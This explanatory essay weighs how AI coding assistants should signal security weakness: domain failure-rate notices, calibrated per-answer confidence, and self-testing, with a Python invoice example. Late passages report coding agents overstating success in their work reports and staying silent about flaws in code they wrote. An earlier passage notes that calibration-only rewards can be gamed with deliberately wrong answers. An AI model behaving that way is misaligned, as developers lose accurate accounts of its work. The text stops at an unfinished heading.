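A model can't learn its own failure rates from its original training data, because testers can measure them only once the model exists. Somebody has to supply the figures afterwards. Otherwise, if a user asks where the model is weak, it may repeat what people wrote about older models.

A company could put a short list of a model's weak security domains in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation, and replace the list with each new version. The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models already include detailed instructions on particular topics, such as child safety. Measured failure rates would also fit in the more specific guidelines that Anthropic gives Claude, which the company describes as often containing "detailed knowledge or context that Claude doesn't have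 by default".

Neither a notice in the system prompt nor documentation reaches everyone. Coding tools from other companies often use their own system prompts, so their makers would have to copy the notice and keep it up to date. Documentation can give fuller figures, but only to developers who read it.

The figures must also describe the specific model being used. Veracode's 13% and 85% are averages over many models. The best overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, while more than half of the models passed only 50% to 53%. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. A notice based on industry averages could therefore warn about a weakness that a particular assistant doesn't have, or leave out one that it does.

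Results from standard tests may not carry over to real projects. Fedorova and colleagues found that their reliability estimates worked best on the set of questions used to calibrate them. An agent that runs a scanner and repairs its own code may also have a very different failure rate from the same model answering once.

Supporters of domain notices can reply that rough figures are often good enough. If an update reduces the failure rate in the weak domain from 85% to 60%, the threshold rises from 44 to about 63 minutes, and the old notice is wrong only for losses between those two figures. An outdated notice does more harm if the update changes which domain is weaker. Testing every new version before renewing its notices would guard against this.

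### A test of notices outside security

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested something close to domain notices. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One third worked alone. Another third received an AI's suggestions and were told it was 90% accurate. The remaining third also saw notices about the types of item the AI handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

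Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten from its weak groups. On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notices were significantly more accurate than people working alone. There was no significant gain on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored around 90%. The notices did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI's suggestions alone in any of the three tasks.

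How much a notice about the AI's weak groups helped people on those groups depended on whether they could do better themselves. Participants could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart when working alone, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong suggestions, and recovered when a notice warned them. With fake reviews, a notice did not help on the weak groups, probably because participants had no good way to find the right answer themselves. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how to test for an ownership check gains little from learning that the assistant is weak on access control.

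Cabrera and colleagues also found that people shown notices tended to rely more on the AI for items without a notice. That helped when the AI was 95% accurate on those items. It would be riskier in security, where even the strong domain in the worked example has a 13% failure rate. The participants were not experts and their tasks involved choosing a label, so the results are only a rough guide to how programmers would respond.

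Cabrera and colleagues drew on earlier research to design notices that are simple, give people something they can act on, and cover only common or serious problems, partly because people start to ignore warnings they see too often. They argue that a company might announce a weakness instead of fixing it because repairs need new data, take time and can cause failures elsewhere, and a notice can protect users in the meantime.

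### Who holds this view

Few researchers or companies have argued that assistants should say which security domains they are weak in. Veracode comes close when it advises security teams to focus their reviews "where models are least dependable". But its advice is for the teams, not the assistant, and Veracode sells security testing.

Bappy and colleagues want coding assistants to present security-sensitive code differently from routine code, by pointing out hidden assumptions and showing alternatives where misplaced trust would do the most harm. In the decision rule, this proposal mainly concerns $L$, the harm from a missed flaw, while a domain notice concerns $p$, the chance that there is a flaw. The two can vary independently, since an assistant could be very reliable on sensitive cryptographic code and unreliable on a page that displays harmless comments.

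Companies' general guidance allows domain notices but does not require them. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for model behavior, says models can reduce the impact of errors by, among other things, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice". That advice also concerns $L$, and it agrees with the decision rule when losses are large. It would lead a developer to check the invoice function if the developer realized that a few lines of code for fetching an invoice were high-stakes.

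## The view that assistants should hedge each answer by their confidence in it

Every security domain mixes easy questions with hard ones. In access control, showing logged-in users their own profile is routine, while deciding which hospital staff may open which patients' records is difficult. A general warning about access control makes the good answers seem less reliable than they are. It also doesn't help developers catch the bad ones, because a developer who has seen the same warning above twenty sound functions has no particular reason to stop at the flawed one.

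Supporters of answer-level hedging want the assistant to express doubt only when it has reason to doubt the specific answer it is giving. Suppose again that 25 of an assistant's 50 access-control answers are wrong, and that a reviewer has time to check 25 answers, with an 80% chance of catching the flaw in each wrong one. If the assistant gives only a domain notice, the reviewer picks answers at random and finds 10 flaws on average. If the assistant instead gives half the answers 80% confidence and the other half 20%, and is calibrated, the reviewer can check the less confident half, which contains 20 of the wrong answers, and find 16 flaws on average.

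Hedging would then differ between domains without any rule about domains. The assistant's average confidence would be 50% in access control and perhaps 90% in cryptography, so developers would see far more hedges in access control. But this works only if the assistant is calibrated within each domain, not just overall.

There is also an argument against training models to give fixed warnings at all. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith argue that even narrow rules can have broad effects on a model. They worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, could come to care more about covering itself than about helping. Training a model to add an automatic notice to every access-control answer might have a similar effect.

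### The hedge on the invoice request

For the invoice function, an assistant that hedges each answer by its confidence might say, "This should return the right invoice, but I think there's about a 40% chance that it's secure." If the developer then asked for a routine password-storage function, the assistant would supply the code without a hedge.

The hedge separates two claims because the model may have high confidence in one and low confidence in the other. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats an answer as a series of assertions, each with its own level of certainty. In its example, a model's answer states without a hedge that Barack Obama is an American politician, but marks his 1961 birth year as uncertain. If the assistant gave a single vague hedge about the invoice function, the developer wouldn't know whether it meant that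 the code might crash or that it might leak data.

Users can also put the confidence number directly into the rule for deciding whether to check an answer. If a check takes 30 minutes and finds 80% of flaws, an answer with 40% confidence is worth checking when a missed flaw would lose the user more than about 63 minutes. Another answer in the same domain could have 95% confidence, which raises the threshold to 750 minutes.

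### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence. After it writes the invoice function, it is told something like "State the probability that this function is secure," and it writes a number. This works with any model that produces text, but the number is also generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for its confidence on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 40% of them correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by 53 percentage points on average.

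Another method uses the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into one score:

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Averaging this way stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A four-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.78.

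This score is weak because it measures the probability of the wording rather than of the claim. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even if the model is sure of the claim. The invoice function could have the opposite problem, because code that fetches a record by its number is so common that every token may be highly probable, whether or not an ownership check follows. One way around this is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read the probability it gives to the word "True".

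Token probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers. On Damani and colleagues' multi-paragraph questions, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of all the methods compared. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, partly because the model usually reached an answer in its reasoning before writing it down, which inflated them. Some companies also don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

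Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) collected 20 extra answers to each question. A second model compared each statement in the original answer with each extra answer, scoring 1 if the extra answer supported the statement, 0 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. The average score is the first model's confidence in the statement.

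Suppose the assistant's invoice function has no ownership check. If 12 of 20 further attempts also leave it out and eight include it, the assistant's confidence in its version is 60%, and the disagreement is a useful clue. If all 20 leave it out, its confidence is 100% even though the check is still missing, because agreement measures consistency rather than correctness. Measuring agreement also takes much more computation, since the assistant must write 21 functions to deliver one.

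### Training models to state their confidence

Without special training, chatbots can be poor at hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues also analysed five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%.

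Lin and colleagues were the first, to their knowledge, to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write a confidence level after each answer to an arithmetic problem. To choose the confidence level for each training example, they measured how often GPT-3 was right on that type of problem. If it got 30% of one type right, they labeled every example of that type "30%".

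These labels resemble domain failure rates and have the same drawback. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method could teach the model to assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The trained model still coped fairly well with new kinds of question. It had learned from addition and subtraction problems, on which GPT-3's typical accuracy was 21%. The researchers tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, on which typical accuracy was 65%. Its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant confidence chosen to suit the training problems. But its confidence was too low, because it had learned from harder problems.

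Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

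$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term $(q-p)^2$ is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability. If the invoice function has a 40% chance of being secure, stating 40% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Stating 90% raises it to 0.49, and stating 0% raises it to 0.40.

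If the penalty were the only score, the model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited this way. With their combined reward, an honest answer scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, or 0.16 in the invoice example, while a deliberate mistake scores 0. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also lowest at $q = p$, the honest answer would average about −0.27, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

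The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and science that the researchers did not use in this training.

| Training | Accuracy, training task | ECE, training task | AUROC, training task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
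| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. Prompting was a poor substitute, since telling the model trained only on right answers to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

For code, the result of training depends heavily on who or what judges an answer "right". The flawed invoice function passes its ordinary tests, so a company that used those tests to set $y$ would reward the model for being confident in it. To train the model's confidence that code is secure, the company would need exploit tests, including one with a second customer.

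### Matching the facts or matching the model's own confidence

The Brier penalty pushes stated confidence towards the facts. Liu, Yona and colleagues study a different goal, which they call faithful calibration. An answer is faithful if its wording matches the model's internal confidence, which they measure by the agreement among repeated answers. Their score for an answer with $N$ assertions is

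$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert d_n - c_n\rvert$$

Here $d_n$ is how decisively the answer states assertion $n$, as rated by a second model, and $c_n$ is the assistant's internal confidence in that assertion. Suppose the assistant's confidence is 0.95 that the invoice function works and 0.4 that it is secure. If the assistant states both flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.68. If it hedges the security claim to a decisiveness of 0.4, it scores 0.98.

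Matching hedges to the model's confidence conflicts with matching them to the facts when the model is consistently wrong. If all 20 repeated attempts omit the ownership check, an answer faithful to the model's confidence has no hedge, while one that matched the facts would strongly warn the developer. Faithful hedging tells the developer about the model's uncertainty, but it can't warn about errors the model makes consistently.

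Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and scored how well the confidence each model expressed matched its internal confidence. They weighted all levels of internal confidence equally, so a model that states everything flatly scores about 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers also tried three methods designed to match confidence to the facts, and two of them reduced scores from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29.

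More recently, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to express their uncertainty more faithfully. The model writes a confidence figure after each sentence and earns more reward the closer these figures are to its internal confidence. It also predicts how closely they will match. Among answers with an above-average match, training gives more weight to those where the model predicted the match accurately. The reward also includes terms for correct answers and for figures that match the facts.

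On a refined version of the faithfulness score, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, scored 0.61 even with a prompt designed to improve its hedging. Another model then turned the confidence figures into phrases such as "probably" with almost no loss of faithfulness, though people don't always interpret such phrases the same way.

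But the internal confidence that Llama learned to report was not very informative. After training, its Brier score against the facts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.19. For a developer deciding whether to check the invoice function, agreement with the facts matters more than agreement with the model's internal confidence, because a faithful report of misplaced confidence is still misleading.

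### What the developers' published rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or companies building on its models can override. "Express uncertainty" is a default in the February 2025 version, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, so a company could tell its coding assistant to hedge less. Under a separate rule, models should provide information without giving regulated advice. That distinction suits fields such as medicine and law better than a request for an invoice function, since writing code is not usually a regulated profession.

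OpenAI has since revised the document. Its rules are also goals, which models may not always meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the document a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

Anthropic's constitution includes both kinds of calibration. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's uncertainty to rest on evidence and sound reasoning, which is calibration to the facts. They also want Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", which is close to faithfulness. This passage makes no exception for security or any other field.

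In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also object to unnecessary caveats and "wishy-washy" responses, and they treat deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. The extra guidance they have in mind for medical, legal and psychological advice would correct Claude for being too conservative. Their cybersecurity example concerns ambiguous requests, where the main difficulty is deciding whether and how to help, not judging how reliable the answer is.

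People who hold this view still leave room for treating domains differently. They expect some of Anthropic's more specific guidelines to contain "information that helps Claude calibrate its responses in specialized domains". For example, Claude could use measured failure rates for access control to adjust its confidence in each answer without showing users a notice.

### Confidence about systems the model cannot see

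Researchers usually train and test models' confidence on questions with known answers. In security, the right answer often depends on a system that the model can't see. The invoice function would be acceptable in an internal tool whose users all work in billing, or in an application where another component checks ownership before the request arrives. In a public web shop without that check, it would expose customers' data. Critics can reasonably doubt that confidence learned from trivia or arithmetic carries over to such cases.

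One reply is that missing information is a reason for doubt, and that models can learn to treat it as one. Damani and colleagues gave their model eight paragraphs with each question. In a third of cases they left out one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and in another third they left out both. The model could earn a good reward when evidence was missing by lowering its confidence.

A company could do something similar for security by showing a model the invoice function with and without the surrounding code, then testing whether a second customer can open the first customer's invoice. If the function is secure in 40% of the systems where it appears, a model that sees only the function should be 40% confident that it is secure. But that figure depends on the mix of systems in the training data, and a bank's software may differ greatly from a hobby project.

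The evidence on how well a model's confidence carries over to new tasks is mixed. When Damani and colleagues tested a model on tasks other than the one it was trained on, its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.21, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Its confidence scores matched its accuracy less closely but ranked its better answers above its worse ones about as well as before. For a model trained on mathematics, the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25 on other tasks and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60, so the ranking also got worse.

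Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report better results. They trained models on 2,000 questions from a single general-knowledge set, and the models' confidence figures scored at least 0.81 for faithfulness on all ten test sets. However, in a new field, it may be easier to keep a model's stated confidence in line with its internal confidence than with the facts. None of the ten sets tests whether code is secure.

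If a model is more confident in the security answers that are more likely to be right, but its confidence scores are too high or too low, a company can correct the scores afterwards. Yeh and colleagues do this with Platt scaling, a standard method that uses graded answers to fit a correction curve with two adjustable values. A company could fit the curve by running exploit tests on a sample of functions the model wrote, then use it to correct the scores of new answers. It could also fit a separate curve for each security domain, so that each answer's hedge reflects the failure rates behind a domain notice.

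Such a correction adjusts the numbers but not their order within a domain. If the model is just as confident in invoice functions that lack the ownership check as in those that include it, all of them will get the same hedge. The developer would then have no way to tell which function to check, which is the same problem that supporters of answer-level hedging see in domain notices.

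## The view that assistants should name flaws and check their work instead of hedging

Supporters of the third view argue that a developer can do more with a named flaw than with "I'm not sure". They want assistants to find flaws, fix them and test the result, and to hedge only where doubt remains.

The argument is strongest for coding agents, which can run programs. Unlike the rain forecaster in the earlier example, an agent that is unsure whether one customer can open another's invoice can create two test accounts and try. If it instead reports a 40% chance that the function is secure, it leaves the user with a doubt it could have resolved in seconds.

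Checks that take the developer little time also weaken the case for domain notices. The developer's 30-minute check was worthwhile only if a missed flaw would take more than 44 minutes to deal with in the weak domain or 288 minutes in the strong one. If the assistant runs the same check and the developer spends two minutes reading the result, the thresholds fall to about 3 and 19 minutes. Almost any real flaw takes longer than that to deal with, so the assistant should check its answers in both domains.

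### A checked reply to the invoice request

On this view, the assistant would reply to the invoice request with a function like this one, written in Python:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        number=number, customer_id=current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

Unlike the flawed version, this one requires the invoice's customer to match the logged-in user. It identifies the user from the login session, not from the request. If no invoice matches, the server returns "not found", so it doesn't confirm that somebody else's invoice exists.

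The assistant would then state the assumption behind the fix: "Only the customer on an invoice can open it. If accountants or support staff need access too, tell me which ones, because this version refuses them." Finally, it would add a test and run it:

```python
def test_second_customer_is_refused(client):
    log_in(client, "ben")   # Ben owns invoice 1042, Alice owns 1041
    assert client.get("/invoices/1042").status_code == 200
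    assert client.get("/invoices/1041").status_code == 404
```

The test logs in as Ben, confirms that he can open his own invoice (a 200 response means success) and confirms that the server refuses to show him Alice's. Without the first check, a function that refused everybody would pass. The assistant should also run the test on the flawed version to confirm that it fails, because a test that passes on both versions can't detect the flaw.

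### How often assistants warn without being asked

Developers rarely ask for this kind of reply. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked students and freelancers to build a user registration feature and found that they often neglected password security unless the instructions mentioned it. So the assistant has to raise the subject itself.

Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, measured how often chatbots point out security flaws in code. They collected 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, none of which mentioned security. Each included Python or JavaScript code with a vulnerability found by CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known kinds of flaw. Somebody on the forum had pointed out a security problem in half of the questions, but not in the other half. The researchers rewrote the code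 in that second half, for example by renaming variables, so that models could not recall it from their training data. They put every question to three models and read all 900 answers.

| Model | Warned when the forum had raised security | Warned when it had not, with rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

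The abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, although Claude 3's lowest rate was 12%. The gap between the columns suggests that the models were partly repeating warnings from their training data, though the wider variety of flaws in the second set could also explain some of the gap.

In one question, a developer's script fetched a list of web addresses, and "%0A" appeared at the end of each. The script also contained `verify=False`, which stops it from checking the server's certificate and lets an attacker intercept the connection. All three models correctly explained the stray characters and how to remove them, but none mentioned `verify=False`.

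Warning rates also varied by type of flaw. On average, the three models warned about sensitive information in log files in 31% of cases, about passwords and keys written into the code in 30%, and about cross-site scripting in 24%. They warned about code that lets an attacker exhaust a server's resources in 11% of cases, and almost never about file paths that lead out of the intended folder. Some of these rates are based on only a few questions. Missing ownership checks were probably rare in the sample, because CodeQL selected the questions and such flaws seldom match a pattern.

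When the models did warn, they were usually specific. GPT-4 and Llama 3 explained the cause in 95% of their warnings on the first set of questions, compared with 82% for the forum's users. ChatGPT was vaguer in conversations that developers shared online in 2023. It raised security first in 69 of them, but gave details the developer could implement in only 24 of those. In many of the others, it gave only a general reminder to keep "privacy and security in mind", which is no more useful than a hedge.

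Sajadi and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Every question contained flawed code, so a model that warned about everything would have scored 100%.

The three models are now old, but newer ones have not done clearly better. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two chatbots on 100 Python tasks in July and August 2025. GPT-4o warned users of flaws in 22% of the vulnerable programs it wrote, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 14%. These figures cover the models' own code, whereas Sajadi and colleagues tested code that users supplied.

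*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of current models. The researchers removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects, asked an agent to write it again, and ran an input known to trigger the original memory error. When an agent's code was vulnerable, its final message rarely included a warning about the flaw. The rate was 11.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% for Claude Opus 5, and zero for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3.

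The researchers then asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written for bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact flaw in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. This is good evidence for the third view, since the agents found most of the flaws they had failed to mention once they were asked to look. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also notes that models can find vulnerabilities in their own code, and asks why they don't look before answering. However, Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the false alarm rate is again unknown. A memory error is also easier to recognize than a missing ownership check, because it is an error whatever the program is for.

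### Security reminders and tool results

A company could add a reminder about security to every request. Sajadi and colleagues tried this with 50 questions where none of their models had given a warning. When they added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the end of the question, GPT-4 warned about 19 of the 25 flaws in code from the first set, but only 6 of the 25 in rewritten code.

GPT-4 did better when it was also given CodeQL's description of the flaw, dealing with 24 of 25 flaws in the first group and 20 of 25 in the second. In four of the 50 replies, though, it did not answer the original question. One developer who wanted to prevent duplicate database entries received only advice about handling login details. The trial also tested only how a model responds to a correct report, because CodeQL had already found a flaw in every question. A real project would also contain flaws that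 CodeQL misses, so the results overstate how well the tool would do there.

Reminders still help newer agents, but insecure code already in the project can lead them to leave out safeguards. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 42% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the project lacked the necessary safeguard. A reminder to follow security best practices raised that to 68%. When the similar code included the safeguard, the agent wrote secure code 91% of the time even without a reminder.

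Users can weaken warnings without meaning to. Chen and colleagues had chatbots remember an insecure preference, such as using a risky method of loading data "for ease of debugging". In one example, Gemini had warned about that method before, but now wrote the same vulnerable code without the warning. GPT-4o gave warnings 28% of the time when such preferences were in memory and 67% of the time when they were in the request itself. For Gemini, the rates were 15% and 58%.

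### What each kind of check can settle

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, works well for injection because a tool can follow text from a web request into a database query and report any route that lacks protection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that missing ownership checks are harder to detect because code without them looks just like correct code until somebody supplies the intended rule.

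Even when the rule is known, the check can take many forms. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists five. The corrected invoice function uses one of them, a query limited to the user's own records. Another application might compare the owner's name after fetching the invoice, call a permission function in a different file, or check access to the project that the invoice belongs to. A tool that looks for only one form will miss the others or raise false alarms. It may also find a safeguard that does nothing. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which, in every project, agents wrote a component to limit repeated requests but never connected it. The test came from DryRun Security, which sells a competing kind of analysis.

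Running an attack gives firmer evidence, but mainly when the attack succeeds. If Ben opens Alice's invoice, the flaw is real, but if the server refuses him, the test has ruled out only that request. The application might have a second, untested function that returns the same invoice as a PDF.

A second model can read code in any style and follow it across files, but code that looks like a check can mislead it. Yang and colleagues give an example from a business application in which users can delete their own access tokens, a kind of password for programs. Before each deletion, the code checks whether the user may delete a token with a given owner. But it fills in the user's own name as the owner without looking up whose token it is, so the check always passes. When the researchers asked a model to find authorization flaws in this code, it reported none, and when they asked whether anything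 restricted the deletion, it cited this check.

The proposed solution is to rely on the model to identify data that needs protection, but not to confirm that the protection exists. A separate program must confirm each check by tracing where its values come from. On 69 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this combination flagged 85.2% of the flawed ones, compared with 46.7% for the model alone.

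Giving several copies of a model different jobs also helps. In *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one copy planned the program, one advised on security, one wrote the code and one reviewed it. On a set of 119 tasks, the share of GPT-4o's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 50% to 71%. More than a quarter still failed, though GPT-4o is an old model. Reviewers can also distract each other. In a system where they shared one conversation, the functionality reviewer read the security reviewer's comments, started commenting on security too, and missed a bug that broke the program.

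### Questions that only the user can answer

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the problem precisely. For each request $q$, let $P(q)$ be the decision that the application's owner intends, either allow or deny, and let $P_{\text{impl}}(q)$ be the decision that the code makes. The code can be wrong in two ways:

$$\text{Vuln} = \{q : P(q) = \text{deny},\ P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{allow}\}$$

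$$\text{Over} = \{q : P(q) = \text{allow},\ P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{deny}\}$$

The first set contains the security flaws, such as Ben's request for Alice's invoice, which the original function allowed. The second contains legitimate requests that the code refuses. If Alice's accountant should be able to see her invoices, the corrected function blocks Ben but introduces an error of the second kind by refusing the accountant, and the test still passes.

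An assistant can read and test $P_{\text{impl}}$, but it often has to guess $P$. Liu, He and colleagues observe that few applications document the intended rules. *Reparo* (2026) adds that evidence of them is often scattered across code, comments and documentation, and that the access rules developers do write down are often incomplete, outdated or wrong. If nobody has recorded whether accountants may see invoices, more computing power doesn't help. The assistant has to ask, ideally with a specific question such as "Who besides the customer may open an invoice?"

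Agents seldom ask such questions, and developers would tire of an agent that stopped to ask at every function. A reasonable compromise is to apply the stricter rule and say so, as in the invoice reply. An accountant who can't open an invoice will complain, but a customer whose invoice leaks may never find out. The compromise works less well where denying access is dangerous, for example if it locks a doctor out of a patient's records.

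The user's answer doesn't guarantee correct code either. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model translated written access rules into a form that computers can enforce. When a rule depended on ownership, the model left out that condition 60% of the time, and syntax checks did not catch the omission.

Repairs can fail in a similar way. Liu, He and colleagues gave models descriptions of 46 real access-control flaws and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked the attack and kept legitimate functions working. Eight models fixed an average of 38% of the flaws on the first attempt. With help applying their changes and finding the relevant code, they reached 66%, and the best agent fixed 79%. A proposed fix therefore still needs testing, even when it comes with a specific warning.

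### Flaws that the assistant does not notice

An assistant can't name a flaw it hasn't seen. Supporters of hedging can point out that a domain notice would still reach the developer in that case, while with only specific warnings, the developer couldn't tell whether the assistant had missed a flaw or there was none to find.

This objection applies less to standard tests. The assistant can test the invoice function with a second account without suspecting a flaw, as long as it recognizes that the function returns somebody's record. It would also have to recognize this before giving a notice about access control. A company could require the test for every such function, regardless of how the model assesses its own code.

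A harder objection to answer is that a list of warnings can make everything else look safe. Suppose the assistant warns about an outdated encryption setting and a weak password rule but misses the ownership check. The developer fixes both problems and may trust the invoice function more than if the assistant had said nothing. The best remedy is for the assistant to state what it covered: "I tested whether one customer can open another's invoice on this page, but I did not test the PDF download."

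Developers also need a way to confirm that the assistant ran the checks it reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied real conversations in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the report was inaccurate or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of these cases. That is a good reason to save the test where the developer can rerun it, along with its output, though the figure doesn't measure how often reports are false.

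The assistant should fix a flaw when it can, rather than rely on a warning. Naiakshina and colleagues found that 32% of developers who were warned about insecure password storage accepted the code anyway. However, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites an evaluation in which repairs guided by security tools were inconsistent and sometimes introduced new problems, so the assistant should rerun all its tests after each repair.

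### The doubt that remains after a check

Suppose a share $p$ of answers is flawed, and a check finds a share $d$ of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among the answers that pass, the share still flawed is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The table applies this to the two failure rates from the earlier example.

| Share of flaws the check finds | Still flawed in the strong domain | Still flawed in the weak domain |
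|---|---|---|
| No check | 13% | 85% |
| 20% | 11% | 82% |
| 80% | 3% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5% |

If a check finds 80% of flaws, "all tests passed" is reassuring in the strong domain, but in the weak domain more than half of the answers that pass are still flawed. The check reduces the risk in both domains but increases the ratio between the two risks from about 7 to 1 to about 18 to 1. An assistant that checks its work may therefore still need to hedge differently by domain, especially since checks tend to find fewer flaws in access control than in injection defences.

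Such a hedge can be much narrower than "I'm not sure". Yang and colleagues' system sorts its results into functions it has cleared, definite flaws, and cases that depend on something it could not verify. An assistant could do the same and hedge only in the last case. For the invoice function, it might say, "The second-customer test passed. The company's login service also determines who counts as a customer, and I can't see its code, so I'd ask whoever runs it whether two people can share a customer number."

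## Does the security of AI-written code differ by domain?

The case for domain notices depends on assistants failing much more often at some kinds of security work than at others. The 13% and 85% failure rates in the worked examples so far come from Veracode's tests, but other tests rank the domains differently.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) cites a well-known early study in which Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs and found security flaws in 40% of them. A 2023 replication found flaws in about 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). Both results are now dated, and an overall average can't show whether Copilot did worse in some domains than in others.

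### Results by type of flaw

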